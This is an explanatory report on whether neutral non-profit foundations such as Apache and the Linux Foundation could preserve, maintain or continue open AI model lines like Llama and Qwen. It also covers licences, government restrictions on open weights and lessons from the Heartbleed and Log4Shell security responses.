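# Could neutral foundations sustain open AI models and their safety evaluations?

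## How software foundations and open models work

A software foundation is a non-profit legal body that holds the shared assets of an open-source project, such as its name, accounts and money, and sets the rules for running it. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (2023) cites a survey that counted 101 active foundations in 2018, with more than 1,600 projects between them. The Linux Foundation has nearly 1,500 project communities in its care, including the one that develops the core of the Linux operating system, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

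Open AI models have mostly developed outside this system. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Companies such as Meta, with its Llama models, and Alibaba, with Qwen, have put theirs online for anyone to download, but nothing obliges them to publish the next ones. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, wrote in the 2025 report that there has been no "Linux" of AI models to compete with the large proprietary systems. It is therefore still unclear whether foundations could do for models what they already do for software if these companies stopped releasing open models.

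### What a foundation holds

Most open-source projects never join a foundation. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied the written rules of 637 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They note that the overwhelming majority of projects start under a single leader and share power much later, if at all. Other projects are led by a company instead of a founder. In *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) sorted open source into fourteen kinds. In the company-backed kind, one firm earns revenue from the software and controls its direction. In the foundation-governed kind, a neutral non-profit holds the trademark and the intellectual property, and enforces rules under which competing firms can work together. Neutral here means only that no company can change the project's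 licence, name or direction alone.

Because the code is free, anyone can make a fork, a copy that other people develop separately under a new name. The project's name matters because it tells users which copy is the original. The Apache Software Foundation says it lets people use its software for "virtually any purpose" but keeps the Apache name for itself. Control of the website, code repository and social media accounts matters for the same reason. The PyTorch Foundation, for example, manages all three for its AI software project, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

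A foundation also secures rights in the code. Before Apache admits a project, the owners must give the foundation an irrevocable and permanent right to redistribute and work on the code, although the original author keeps the copyright. This protects against relicensing, in which an owner changes the legal terms of future versions, usually from open to restrictive. The original owner can still publish later work under more restrictive terms, but the foundation can continue developing the open version under the old name.

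Foundations also act as legal entities for their projects. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *how it works*, the founders set it up in 1999 partly so that companies and individuals would have something to donate to, and partly to protect volunteers from lawsuits over the software. The foundation signs contracts for accounting, press relations and running its servers.

Linux is an exception to this pattern, because Linus Torvalds, who started the project, owns the trademark on its name, rather than the Linux Foundation.

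A foundation usually doesn't employ the developers who write its software. Apache pays nobody to write code; companies and institutions that use the software pay people to work on it. The Linux Foundation's accounts show the same division at a larger scale. For 2025, it forecast revenue of about $311 million and spending of about $285 million, including $8.4 million (3%) for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A single kernel release, version 6.16, had 2,057 contributors. Divided among them, the year's kernel budget would come to about $4,100 each. This is a crude calculation, since many contributors send in one small patch, but someone else is clearly paying the wages. Nithya Ruff, who chairs the board, wrote in the same report that it is the enterprises "that carry the most water".

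When a company leaves a project, the foundation keeps the name, accounts and rights, but it may lose the company's engineers. Apache insists on a mixture of employers to reduce this risk. When it takes on a new project, it looks at whether the project can attract committers (people with permission to change the code) from unrelated organisations, because developers who all work for one company may all leave at once.

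### A charity and a trade association

Apache and the Linux Foundation are both non-profits, but US law classifies them differently, and they limit companies' power in nearly opposite ways.

Apache is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its members are individuals elected on merit by existing members, and they elect nine directors every year. Companies cannot take part in its governance, and *How the Apache Software Foundation selects open source projects* states that no one can buy a seat on the board.

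The Linux Foundation falls under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations that advance their members' common interests. Its members are mostly companies. Its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) set out three paid classes of membership. Each Platinum member appoints one director, up to a maximum of twenty. The Gold members together elect three directors, and the Silver members elect one. The board may add up to five at-large directors, who must always be fewer than the directors from member companies. Non-profits and governments can join as associates, without a vote. If a Platinum member leaves or loses its membership for not paying, its director leaves the board.

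The Linux Foundation's bylaws once let individual affiliates appoint directors. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* reported that the foundation had removed this provision without any announcement, and observed that the change would increase the power of the corporate members who provide most of the money.

Companies under common control may have no more than two people on the Linux Foundation's board, and no more than one from the same membership class, so one rich company cannot buy control of the board. The safeguard is that rivals watch one another, which works well against a single ambitious firm but much less well against firms acting together. Corporate capture, in which one company or a few gain effective control of a formally shared project, remains possible under these rules.

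Apache's safeguard also has a weakness. Its participants act as individuals, but many of them draw a salary from a company with an interest in the result. Apache recognizes this, and its board may apply extra scrutiny to a project's management committee when people with the same employer dominate it.

The Linux Foundation's directors in 2025 included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which develop AI models, and a strong free model could undercut some of their products. A company can still support a foundation that hosts a competing product. Microsoft sells an operating system and sits on the board of the foundation that hosts Linux. But a company has to believe that it gains more from a shared project than it loses, and it may not believe this about a shared AI model.

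### The governing board and the technical committee

Companies that pay for seats on a foundation's board could also be buying decisions about the code. Large foundations try to prevent this by having a governing board handle money and business while a technical committee makes decisions about the code. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, is a good example of this split. It hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

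Under the December 2023 version of the CNCF (2015) charter, each Platinum member appoints one representative to the governing board. Gold members get one seat for every five members and Silver members one for every ten, up to three seats per class. Four seats go to the technical community: the chair of the technical committee, the chair of a board of end users, and two developers from the hosted projects. The governing board approves the budget, sets trademark policy and directs marketing. It makes no technical decisions beyond agreeing the foundation's overall scope with the technical committee. The Linux Foundation holds the money and charges a fee of 9% on the first million dollars of receipts and 6% on the rest. Every hosted project must transfer its trademark and logo to the Linux Foundation.

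According to the minutes (CNCF, 2026), eighteen voting members attended CNCF's board meeting in December 2025. Fourteen represented companies, from Alibaba Cloud to SUSE, and four held the technical community's seats. One of those four, Christoph Blecker, chaired the meeting as a developer representative, and CNCF's *governing board* page lists Red Hat as Blecker's employer. Red Hat and its parent IBM also had a company representative at the meeting. The charter allows this because it limits a group of related companies to one representative of each type, or two in all.

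According to CNCF, its eleven-member technical committee admits and oversees all the hosted projects. The governing board, which stays out of technical decisions, elects six of the members, a majority. End-user organisations elect two, the committee itself picks two more, and the maintainers of the established projects elect one.

Several rules soften this. At most two committee members may come from one group of related companies, members serve staggered two-year terms, and the committee makes its project decisions in the open. More important, the committee does not manage the code from day to day. Existing projects keep their own technical leadership when they join and are only "lightly" subject to the committee. A company that wanted to steer Kubernetes would probably get further by employing many of its maintainers than by winning votes on the board.

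### How a model differs from source code

All of this machinery developed around source code, and weights behave differently.

A language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text until it learns the general patterns of language. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 open model projects, describes this as the most resource-intensive stage. In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings and safety filtering to turn the raw model into one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The developer then uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where other people download them and adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples.

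A developer can fix a flaw in a program by finding the faulty line and changing it, and a reviewer can read the change. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them would not show a person why the model gave a bad answer. To change the model's behaviour, a developer has to train it further and then test it again, because the new training can disturb behaviour that was fine before. Anyone who has already adapted the flawed weights will usually have to repeat the adaptation on the repaired ones. The developer also cannot withdraw the flawed version, because open-weight models cannot be contained once released (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Old software stays on people's machines too, but its users have established ways of receiving updates.

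The economics of open models also differ from those of open-source software. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's conditions for scattered volunteers to out-produce firms: the work must split into modules of varied sizes, including small ones, and the modules must be easy to combine. Source code fits these conditions well, so two thousand people can each improve part of the Linux kernel. A pre-training run fits them badly, because someone must make one large purchase of computing power before there is anything to improve. Copying the finished weights doesn't deplete them, but hosting, documenting and legally defending them takes labour and money, and users have little reason to contribute if others will.

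Communities also form differently around models than around software. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that people gather around a new model on Hugging Face and then move on to the next one. They tend to ask for documentation or support and seldom help develop the model. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy Apache, whose method depends on a lasting group of developers that can survive the loss of a vendor.

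More hopefully, Linåker and colleagues also found open collaboration on datasets, software and evaluation as well as on the models themselves, and found that participation widens after release. Test suites and datasets can be divided into pieces much as code can. Linåker and colleagues describe RWKV, an open language model project at the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, as having a neutral and collectively owned steward, meaning a body responsible for keeping a project or model available, repaired and governed. This precedent shows that a foundation's legal form can accommodate a model, but not that a foundation can pay for one on the scale of the companies' releases.

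Software foundations' licensing rules fit AI models less well than they fit software. CNCF accepts only software under recognised open-source licences, and it publishes under the Apache License unless its governing board approves an exception. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such licences suit models poorly because they do not allow restrictions on use and do not reflect how people fine-tune and redistribute weights. A software foundation that applied its usual rules to a model would therefore be deciding, perhaps without noticing, the contested question of whether licences should restrict misuse.

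### Open-weight and fully open models

How much a steward can do depends heavily on what the developer published. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also published the training data and code. For most open models, developers publish only the weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation.

The phrase "open source AI" does not settle which of the two a model is. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, so a model can meet the definition while its data stays private. This matters for stewardship because a description of the data helps outsiders understand a model, but anyone who wants to train it again needs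 the text itself.

A new team with enough computing power could repeat a fully open model's training run and get something close to the original. If only the weights are released, the team can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. This is like having a finished program without its source code, except that weights are much easier to modify usefully.

### Three levels of stewardship

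Keeping a model alive can mean three quite different commitments.

*Preserving* a model means keeping its weights available, with their licence and documentation. This requires storage, a stable address, and someone to answer legal complaints. Open weights are enough if the licence permits redistribution. Foundations already do the same for software when they archive a project that has lost its developers.

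*Maintaining* a model means repairing its weights and testing them again. The steward needs engineers, some computing power for further training, and people who can run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can cause or assist harm and how well its safeguards hold. It can do some of this work with open weights alone. Having the training data makes the work easier because the team can look for the source of a flaw as well as train the model not to show it.

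*Continuing* a model means training its successors to maintain a model line, the series of models that one developer releases under one name. The steward has to find data, staff and computing power for each new pre-training run. It could save money by training further from the last public weights, but the new model would then inherit whatever the earlier model learned from undisclosed data.

Maintaining software is nearly the same as continuing to develop it, because developers' patches add up to a new system after a few years. Small repairs to an old AI model, however many, don't produce a much more capable one. As better models appear elsewhere, most users of a preserved or maintained model will leave, judging by the evidence from Hugging Face. A foundation might therefore preserve and maintain a model competently and still fail to replace the company that made it.

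### Four questions for any arrangement

*Who governs?* Formally, a foundation's bylaws determine who elects the board and who elects the people who make technical decisions. Governing a model also includes choices that software boards rarely face, such as which data to train on and whether the model is safe enough to release.

A company can gain control of a foundation's project through board seats, by employing most of the maintainers, by keeping the trademark, or by owning enough of the copyright to relicense later versions. If the project is a model, a company can also gain control by being the only member able to supply the computing power.

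Someone has to receive reports of flaws, write and test fixes, and tell users. Volunteers may do this for code. Ouf and Hussein write that a handful of volunteers often maintain widely used components, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. Doing the same for a model also takes computing power and evaluators.

When a sponsor, the company that pays for most of the development, abandons a software project, other programmers can read the source code and carry on. If a sponsor abandons an open-weight model, the public keeps only the last weights released, because the data, the training code and the computing budget stay with the company.

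## Llama and Qwen: open model lines whose owners changed course

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are two of the most widely used open model lines, and neither had a foundation supporting it. In 2026 Meta stopped publishing its best models, and Alibaba lost the engineer who had led Qwen.

### Meta moves from Llama to Muse

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only. Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use except by the largest services, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and Llama 4 a year later.

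On 8 April 2026 Meta announced its next model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. It was the first product of the company's new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had drawn a middling reaction from users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Muse family would also include new open models. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reported that Meta added a paid tier for developers in July.

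Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face (2026). Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate its larger Muse Spark. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*.

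Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training, that the model met the release thresholds of Meta's own risk framework, and that a full evaluation report would come later.

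By then, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, the company had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, and Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, cited security and performance as reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

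Meta introduced Muse Ember on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a model for the routine work that AI agents repeat all day. TrustList's product listing, *Muse Ember* (2026), reports that Meta's page does not mention open weights. So Meta now keeps both its strongest and its cheapest models closed, and publishes the weights of some models in between. The Llama line seems to have ended. In August, Meta still offered Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, but no newer Llama models.

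### Qwen loses its technical lead

Alibaba's cloud division launched Qwen in April 2023, with Lin Junyang in charge. On 4 March 2026, two days after the team published a set of small Qwen3.5 models, Lin wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Several colleagues reportedly resigned around the same time (Caixin Global, *In Profile*, 2026). The head of Qwen's coding models had already left for Meta in January.

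The reported cause was a disagreement over how to organise the work. Lin wanted to keep pre-training and post-training together and have the Qwen team control more of its own computing infrastructure, while Alibaba was giving products higher priority. Openness does not seem to have been the issue. People inside the company told Caixin Global that the open-source strategy belonged to Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, more than to Lin, and Alibaba reaffirmed that strategy within days.

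Qwen would fail the Apache Software Foundation's test that committers come from unrelated employers. An argument inside one company unsettled the whole model line, though no licence changed and no published model disappeared.

Alibaba had never opened all its models. It offered Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025), its largest models at the time, only through its own services, and published smaller ones on Hugging Face. After Lin left, it reportedly limited some models to its own services again, then reportedly published the weights of a large model called Qwen3.8.

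Qwen's popularity did not suffer. By August 2026 Alibaba had published more than 460 open models, and other developers had made over 300,000 variants of them, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The three billion downloads cover only six months, but in March Caixin Global had put the total since launch at just over one billion, so the two figures were probably counted differently. Hugging Face counted only 227 million downloads for Meta's models in 2026, so Qwen's lead is still hard to doubt.

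### Why companies open models and why they stop

A company that publishes a model's weights lets other firms sell access to it. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, the economists Jamison and Yu (2026) modelled what the company gets in return. The owner first chooses how open to make a model. Outside developers then choose which model to build on, and the owner learns from their fine-tuning methods, bug reports and usage, which helps it train a better successor.

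The owner should keep opening the model until the losses from opening it slightly further equal the gains. The gains are the value of extra users now and of a better model later. The losses are those caused by openness, such as help to rivals and lost sales, and exclude the cost of training.

Jamison and Yu applied this to 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, including its weights, licence and training data, and measured adoption by how many developers on Hugging Face built on it. The short-term benefits were less than half the costs. By this estimate, a company opens a model mostly for the expected benefit to its next one, and has little reason to continue if it stops expecting that benefit or needs income from the current model.

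The exact share is somewhat uncertain. The method assumes that companies choose the level of openness that is best for them, and that only these two kinds of gain matter. If Meta opened a model to attract researchers or win over politicians, the calculation could count that as an investment in future models. The method also sets the costs of openness to match the choices companies had made. The evidence that outside developers improve the next model comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant.

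They also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models get better. In their estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is clearly positive for the median model (*q* = 0.169), reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43, and is negative for the best model in the sample (*q* = 0.575). They suggest this is probably because few developers can run the strongest models on their own machines. Following earlier research, they also assume that openness costs the owner more as a model approaches the frontier, because the owner could sell access to it instead.

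Meta's record fits this account quite well. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Two years later Meta was selling access to Muse Spark, and it published version 1.2 only once it had something better to sell. Alibaba's practice of keeping its largest models closed also fits. The Chinese company Moonshot is harder to explain, since its open model K3 comes close to the best closed systems.

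Another reason some companies give models away is that they make their money on something else. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) argued that Microsoft and Meta gain when models become cheap, because cheap models raise demand for the products they sell alongside them. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, had "less faith in Meta" because of its new leadership. Four weeks later, Meta released Muse Glimmer.

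### Governments could also end open releases

A company's decision ends one model line, but a government could stop many at once, and in the summer of 2026 the United States discussed doing so. On 12 July Lambert wrote that, according to many sources, the White House was considering an executive order on open models, though there was no official text. Lambert thought an order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use at first. The most likely next step, Lambert thought, was a ban or an indefinite delay for any open model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models of that time.

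The worry was that an open model would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A company can cut off someone who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall weights it has released. Lambert replied that a ban in one country would achieve little, because attackers could still download the same weights elsewhere. Unauthorized users can also get access to closed models, as outsiders did with Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a few testers.

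On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, but not Anthropic. The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one. Many of them sell hosting, chips or applications for open models, so they had money at stake. The signatories also asked the government to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which a foundation could hold.

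Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". But as Rai notes, the US briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, the same summer, so it is willing to restrict AI models. A foundation would offer little protection against such a rule, because a US foundation has to obey US law. At most, it could make sure that copies exist in other countries before a ban takes effect.

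### Open and closed models at the end of 2026

The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, were closed and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. Companies have since released stronger closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so the three-point gap is probably out of date.

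The gap is wider on some kinds of work. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text (tokens are word fragments), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Closed models also lead on expert professional work. Developers also have trouble putting open models into service. Mozilla's survey found that these models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

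Open models are nevertheless widely used. In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but the pattern matches Qwen's download figures. Even Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the most capable *US* open-weight model. Capelouto (2026) noted in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western companies released open models in one week around the start of October. For now, though, anyone who wants the strongest open models mostly depends on what a few Chinese companies decide to publish.

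### What users keep and what they lose

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, users would keep the models they already had. Companies could still run them, adapt them and pay other firms to host them. Preserving even a very large model is fairly cheap. Meta says two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run Muse Spark Open.

Users would lose the next model, and Lambert points out that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that pace, the best open models a year from now would handle tasks about eight times as long as those a model frozen today could handle. Users could switch to another company's line, as many presumably did when Llama stalled, but they would have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing on the new model.

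They would also lose the owner's repairs and tests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. If someone finds a way around it, Meta is the obvious party to train and test a better version, and no one else has that duty. Of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 24% already named maintenance and updates as a difficulty with open models, close behind computing costs and security concerns.

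### What a licence lets a steward inherit

An outside steward that wanted to take over an abandoned model would first check its licence. Meta released Llama 4 under its own community licence. Muse Glimmer and the open Qwen3 models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is common in software projects.

| | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and modifying | Free, but the steward must pass on Meta's terms and display "Built with Llama" | Free, but the steward must keep the licence and notices |
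| Limits on users | Meta's use policy applies, and the largest companies need Meta's permission | None |
| Name of a modified model | Must begin with "Llama" | May mention the original only to describe where the model came from |
| Ending the licence | Meta may end it if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model | The copyright licence is irrevocable; suing over patents ends the patent licence |

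The Llama and Qwen licences would both let a foundation preserve a model, repair it and train it further, but Llama's conditions cause problems. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. This rule covers several of the companies most able to pay for a steward. The foundation could not waive it, because it would be passing on Meta's licence rather than granting its own.

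Meta's use policy for Llama 4, which AboutCode reproduces in its database of licences, withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that take in images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so a foundation in Brussels could not adopt any of them.

The Llama 3 licence banned using the model's output to improve other language models. This ruled out distilling an old Llama into a new model of a different family, which is one of the cheaper ways to build a successor. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta dropped the ban in version 3.1. A model trained on Llama's output must still have a name beginning with "Llama".

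Both licences would make it awkward for a foundation to name its own version of a model. A foundation that modified Llama 4 would have to use Meta's trademark, and the goodwill from that use would belong to Meta. Apache 2.0 lets people change the work, sell it and distribute their version under other terms, according to FOSSA, which sells licence-checking tools. But it gives no permission to use the owner's trade names or trademarks, as the Apache Software Foundation notes in its trademark policy. A foundation could therefore train a successor to Qwen and say that it started from Qwen, but would have to give it another name. Alibaba could meanwhile use "Qwen" for a closed model. Foundations such as CNCF avoid this problem by requiring projects to hand over their trademarks when they join, while the owner is still willing.

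Muse Spark Open has a different licence, the Muse Model License. Meta says its "limited commercial terms" allow many developers to use the model for free, which implies that some will have to pay. Llama 4, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open each come with different rights, so a steward could not treat Meta's open models as one family.

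## OpenSSL and Log4j: how foundations respond to security flaws

A licence can allow a steward to repair what it inherits, but someone still has to learn about flaws, fix them and get the fixed version to users. Software projects have a settled routine for this, but two emergencies severely strained it. Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, an Apache Software Foundation project.

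### From private report to installed fix

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or take control. Someone who finds one should report it privately, usually by emailing the project's published security address. The maintainers check the report, then write and test a fix. They may ask everyone who knows about the flaw to keep it secret until the fix is ready, a practice called an embargo.

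The flaw also gets an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. Apache can issue CVE numbers for its own projects, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the board to study major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The project then releases the fixed version with a public warning, and analysts at a US standards agency score the flaw's severity on a scale that goes up to 10.

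Users have to do the rest. Many of them don't know they run the faulty component, because it came inside a product they bought. They have to wait for the product's maker to update it and then install the update themselves.

Speed matters because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In 2022, attackers worked out how to exploit flaws in VMware's products within 48 hours of the company releasing its updates. Open-source projects are more exposed because many write their fixes in public, where anyone can read them before the release.

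### Heartbleed and OpenSSL's finances

OpenSSL encrypts the traffic between browsers and websites. One of its features lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The faulty version did not check the length the sender claimed against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few characters, ask for thousands in return, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the private keys that protect a site's traffic.

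Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014, two years after the faulty code was added to OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it left 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites open to attack. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices that year.

The OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. According to an essay in ACM Queue, this would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time on a codebase of more than half a million lines.

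That figure understates the foundation's income. Steve Marquess, who managed its money, explained in an April 2014 essay (carried in full by Zeus News) that the foundation also sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour. Even so, it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. With few exceptions, customers paid for particular features, not for reviewing old code or managing releases.

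The project was also short of people. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and he lived on the contract work. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to carry out. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were unanswered, and the developers were still supporting a version from 2005.

About two hundred people sent donations in the week after the news broke, mostly $5 or $10 each. The donations totaled about $9,000, which would buy 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Marquess called for at least six full-time developers and argued that the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them.

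### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Some users replaced OpenSSL with their own forks. Google made BoringSSL for Android and its Chrome browser, and the OpenBSD project, which develops a security-focused operating system, made LibreSSL. Both teams began by removing old code.

The Linux Foundation chose to pay for repairs. On 24 April 2014 it announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. It asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years and offered each a seat on the steering committee, according to eWeek. The first donors included Amazon, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and together they pledged at least $3.9 million, according to O'Neill's *Facebook, Google pledge $3.9 million for open-source initiative*.

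By the end of May, Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce had joined the initiative. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported the new total, which matches eighteen companies at $300,000 each, just as the earlier $3.9 million matches thirteen. Spread over three years, $5.4 million came to about $1.8 million a year for all the projects the fund wanted to help.

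The fund's first grants went to OpenSSL; OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines; and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step (Linux Foundation, 2014). For OpenSSL, the fund paid for two full-time developers and an outside security audit, while other donations paid for two more developers. It also supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy. In June 2015 the fund gave nearly $500,000 to three more projects (Linux Foundation, 2015).

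In Linux Magazine's *Core Values* (2017), Nicko van Someren, who spoke for the initiative, said that it looked for projects at risk so that it could help them before an urgent problem arose. But companies had paid only after a disaster, and a fund of this size could support only a few projects at a time.

In 2020 the Linux Foundation launched the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which absorbed the initiative and a security coalition led by GitHub. OpenSSF widened the work beyond grants to include security tools, guidance and free courses, which can reach projects that will never get a grant. In its account of 2025, OpenSSF (2026) reported 117 member organisations and nearly 20,000 course enrolments.

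### What changed in OpenSSL

Walden measured what happened to OpenSSL, using its code, its list of vulnerabilities and an interview with one developer. The study fitted a line to each monthly measure before a cutoff date and another line after it:

*y* = α + τ*D* + β₁(*t* − *c*) + β₂*D*(*t* − *c*) + ε

Here *y* is the measure in month *t*, such as the number of commits (recorded changes to the code), and *c* is the cutoff month. *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. The line before the cutoff has slope β₁ and reaches α at the cutoff. The level then jumps by τ and the slope changes by β₂. The error term ε is the difference between the actual measure and the value on the line.

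Using April 2014 as the cutoff, Walden estimated that OpenSSL's activity jumped from about 46 commits a month to about 168. The monthly figures vary a lot, and the model explains only about half of that variation, but the jump is almost four times its standard error. The team grew from two main developers to fifteen members by December 2014. Before Heartbleed, 51 people had contributed code. In the following five and a half years 554 did, although 60% of them made only one change.

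The code itself changed more slowly. The team spent most of a year recruiting people and agreeing on policies, so Walden put the cutoff for the code measures at February 2015, when the large clean-up began. The code shrank by about 11% then, partly because developers deleted support for obsolete machines and insecure old protocols. It also became simpler on several measures, including how deeply conditions are nested inside one another. But the nesting measure fell in the month when the team reformatted all the code, which shouldn't change the logic, so the new layout may explain part of that drop.

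The project found many more flaws after Heartbleed than before it:

| Period | Flaws reported | Flaws per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were in code that developers wrote after Heartbleed, and the other 86 were in older code. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws is a poor sign of security, since it may only mean that nobody is looking for more.

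The gains had mostly lasted when the study ended in 2019. The code grew again as developers added features, but its complexity kept falling and the team kept up its new testing. From 2017, two authorised developers had to approve every change, one of them from the project's management committee.

The study can't show how much of this the Linux Foundation's money achieved. Funding, publicity, new volunteers and free testing by Google all arrived within a few years of one another, and there is no similar project without them for comparison. The audit the initiative paid for seems to have played a small part, since only one entry in OpenSSL's vulnerability list credits the auditors. All sixteen entries that name a method credit fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. Nine of those name Google's own fuzzing service. The strongest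 argument for the fund is that it paid for developers who could act on what others found.

### Log4Shell

Through Apache, Log4j already had rules for approving code, a security team and a private address for reporting security flaws, all of which OpenSSL had lacked. But Log4j's developers were volunteers.

Other programs use Log4j to record what they do. In July 2013 the Log4j team accepted a contributed feature that let the software fetch data from another computer when a message it was recording contained a certain kind of text. An attacker could type such text into anything a program might record, such as a login box, and Log4j would download code from the attacker's server and run it. Nobody reported the problem for eight years.

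The Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed what happened in late 2021:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud emails Apache a description and a working demonstration |
| 29–30 November | Apache developers start work on a fix, in public |
| 1 December | A technology company sees the first known use of the flaw, probably someone testing the demonstration |
| 5–6 December | The developers add the fix to the code and prepare version 2.15.0 for release |
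| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
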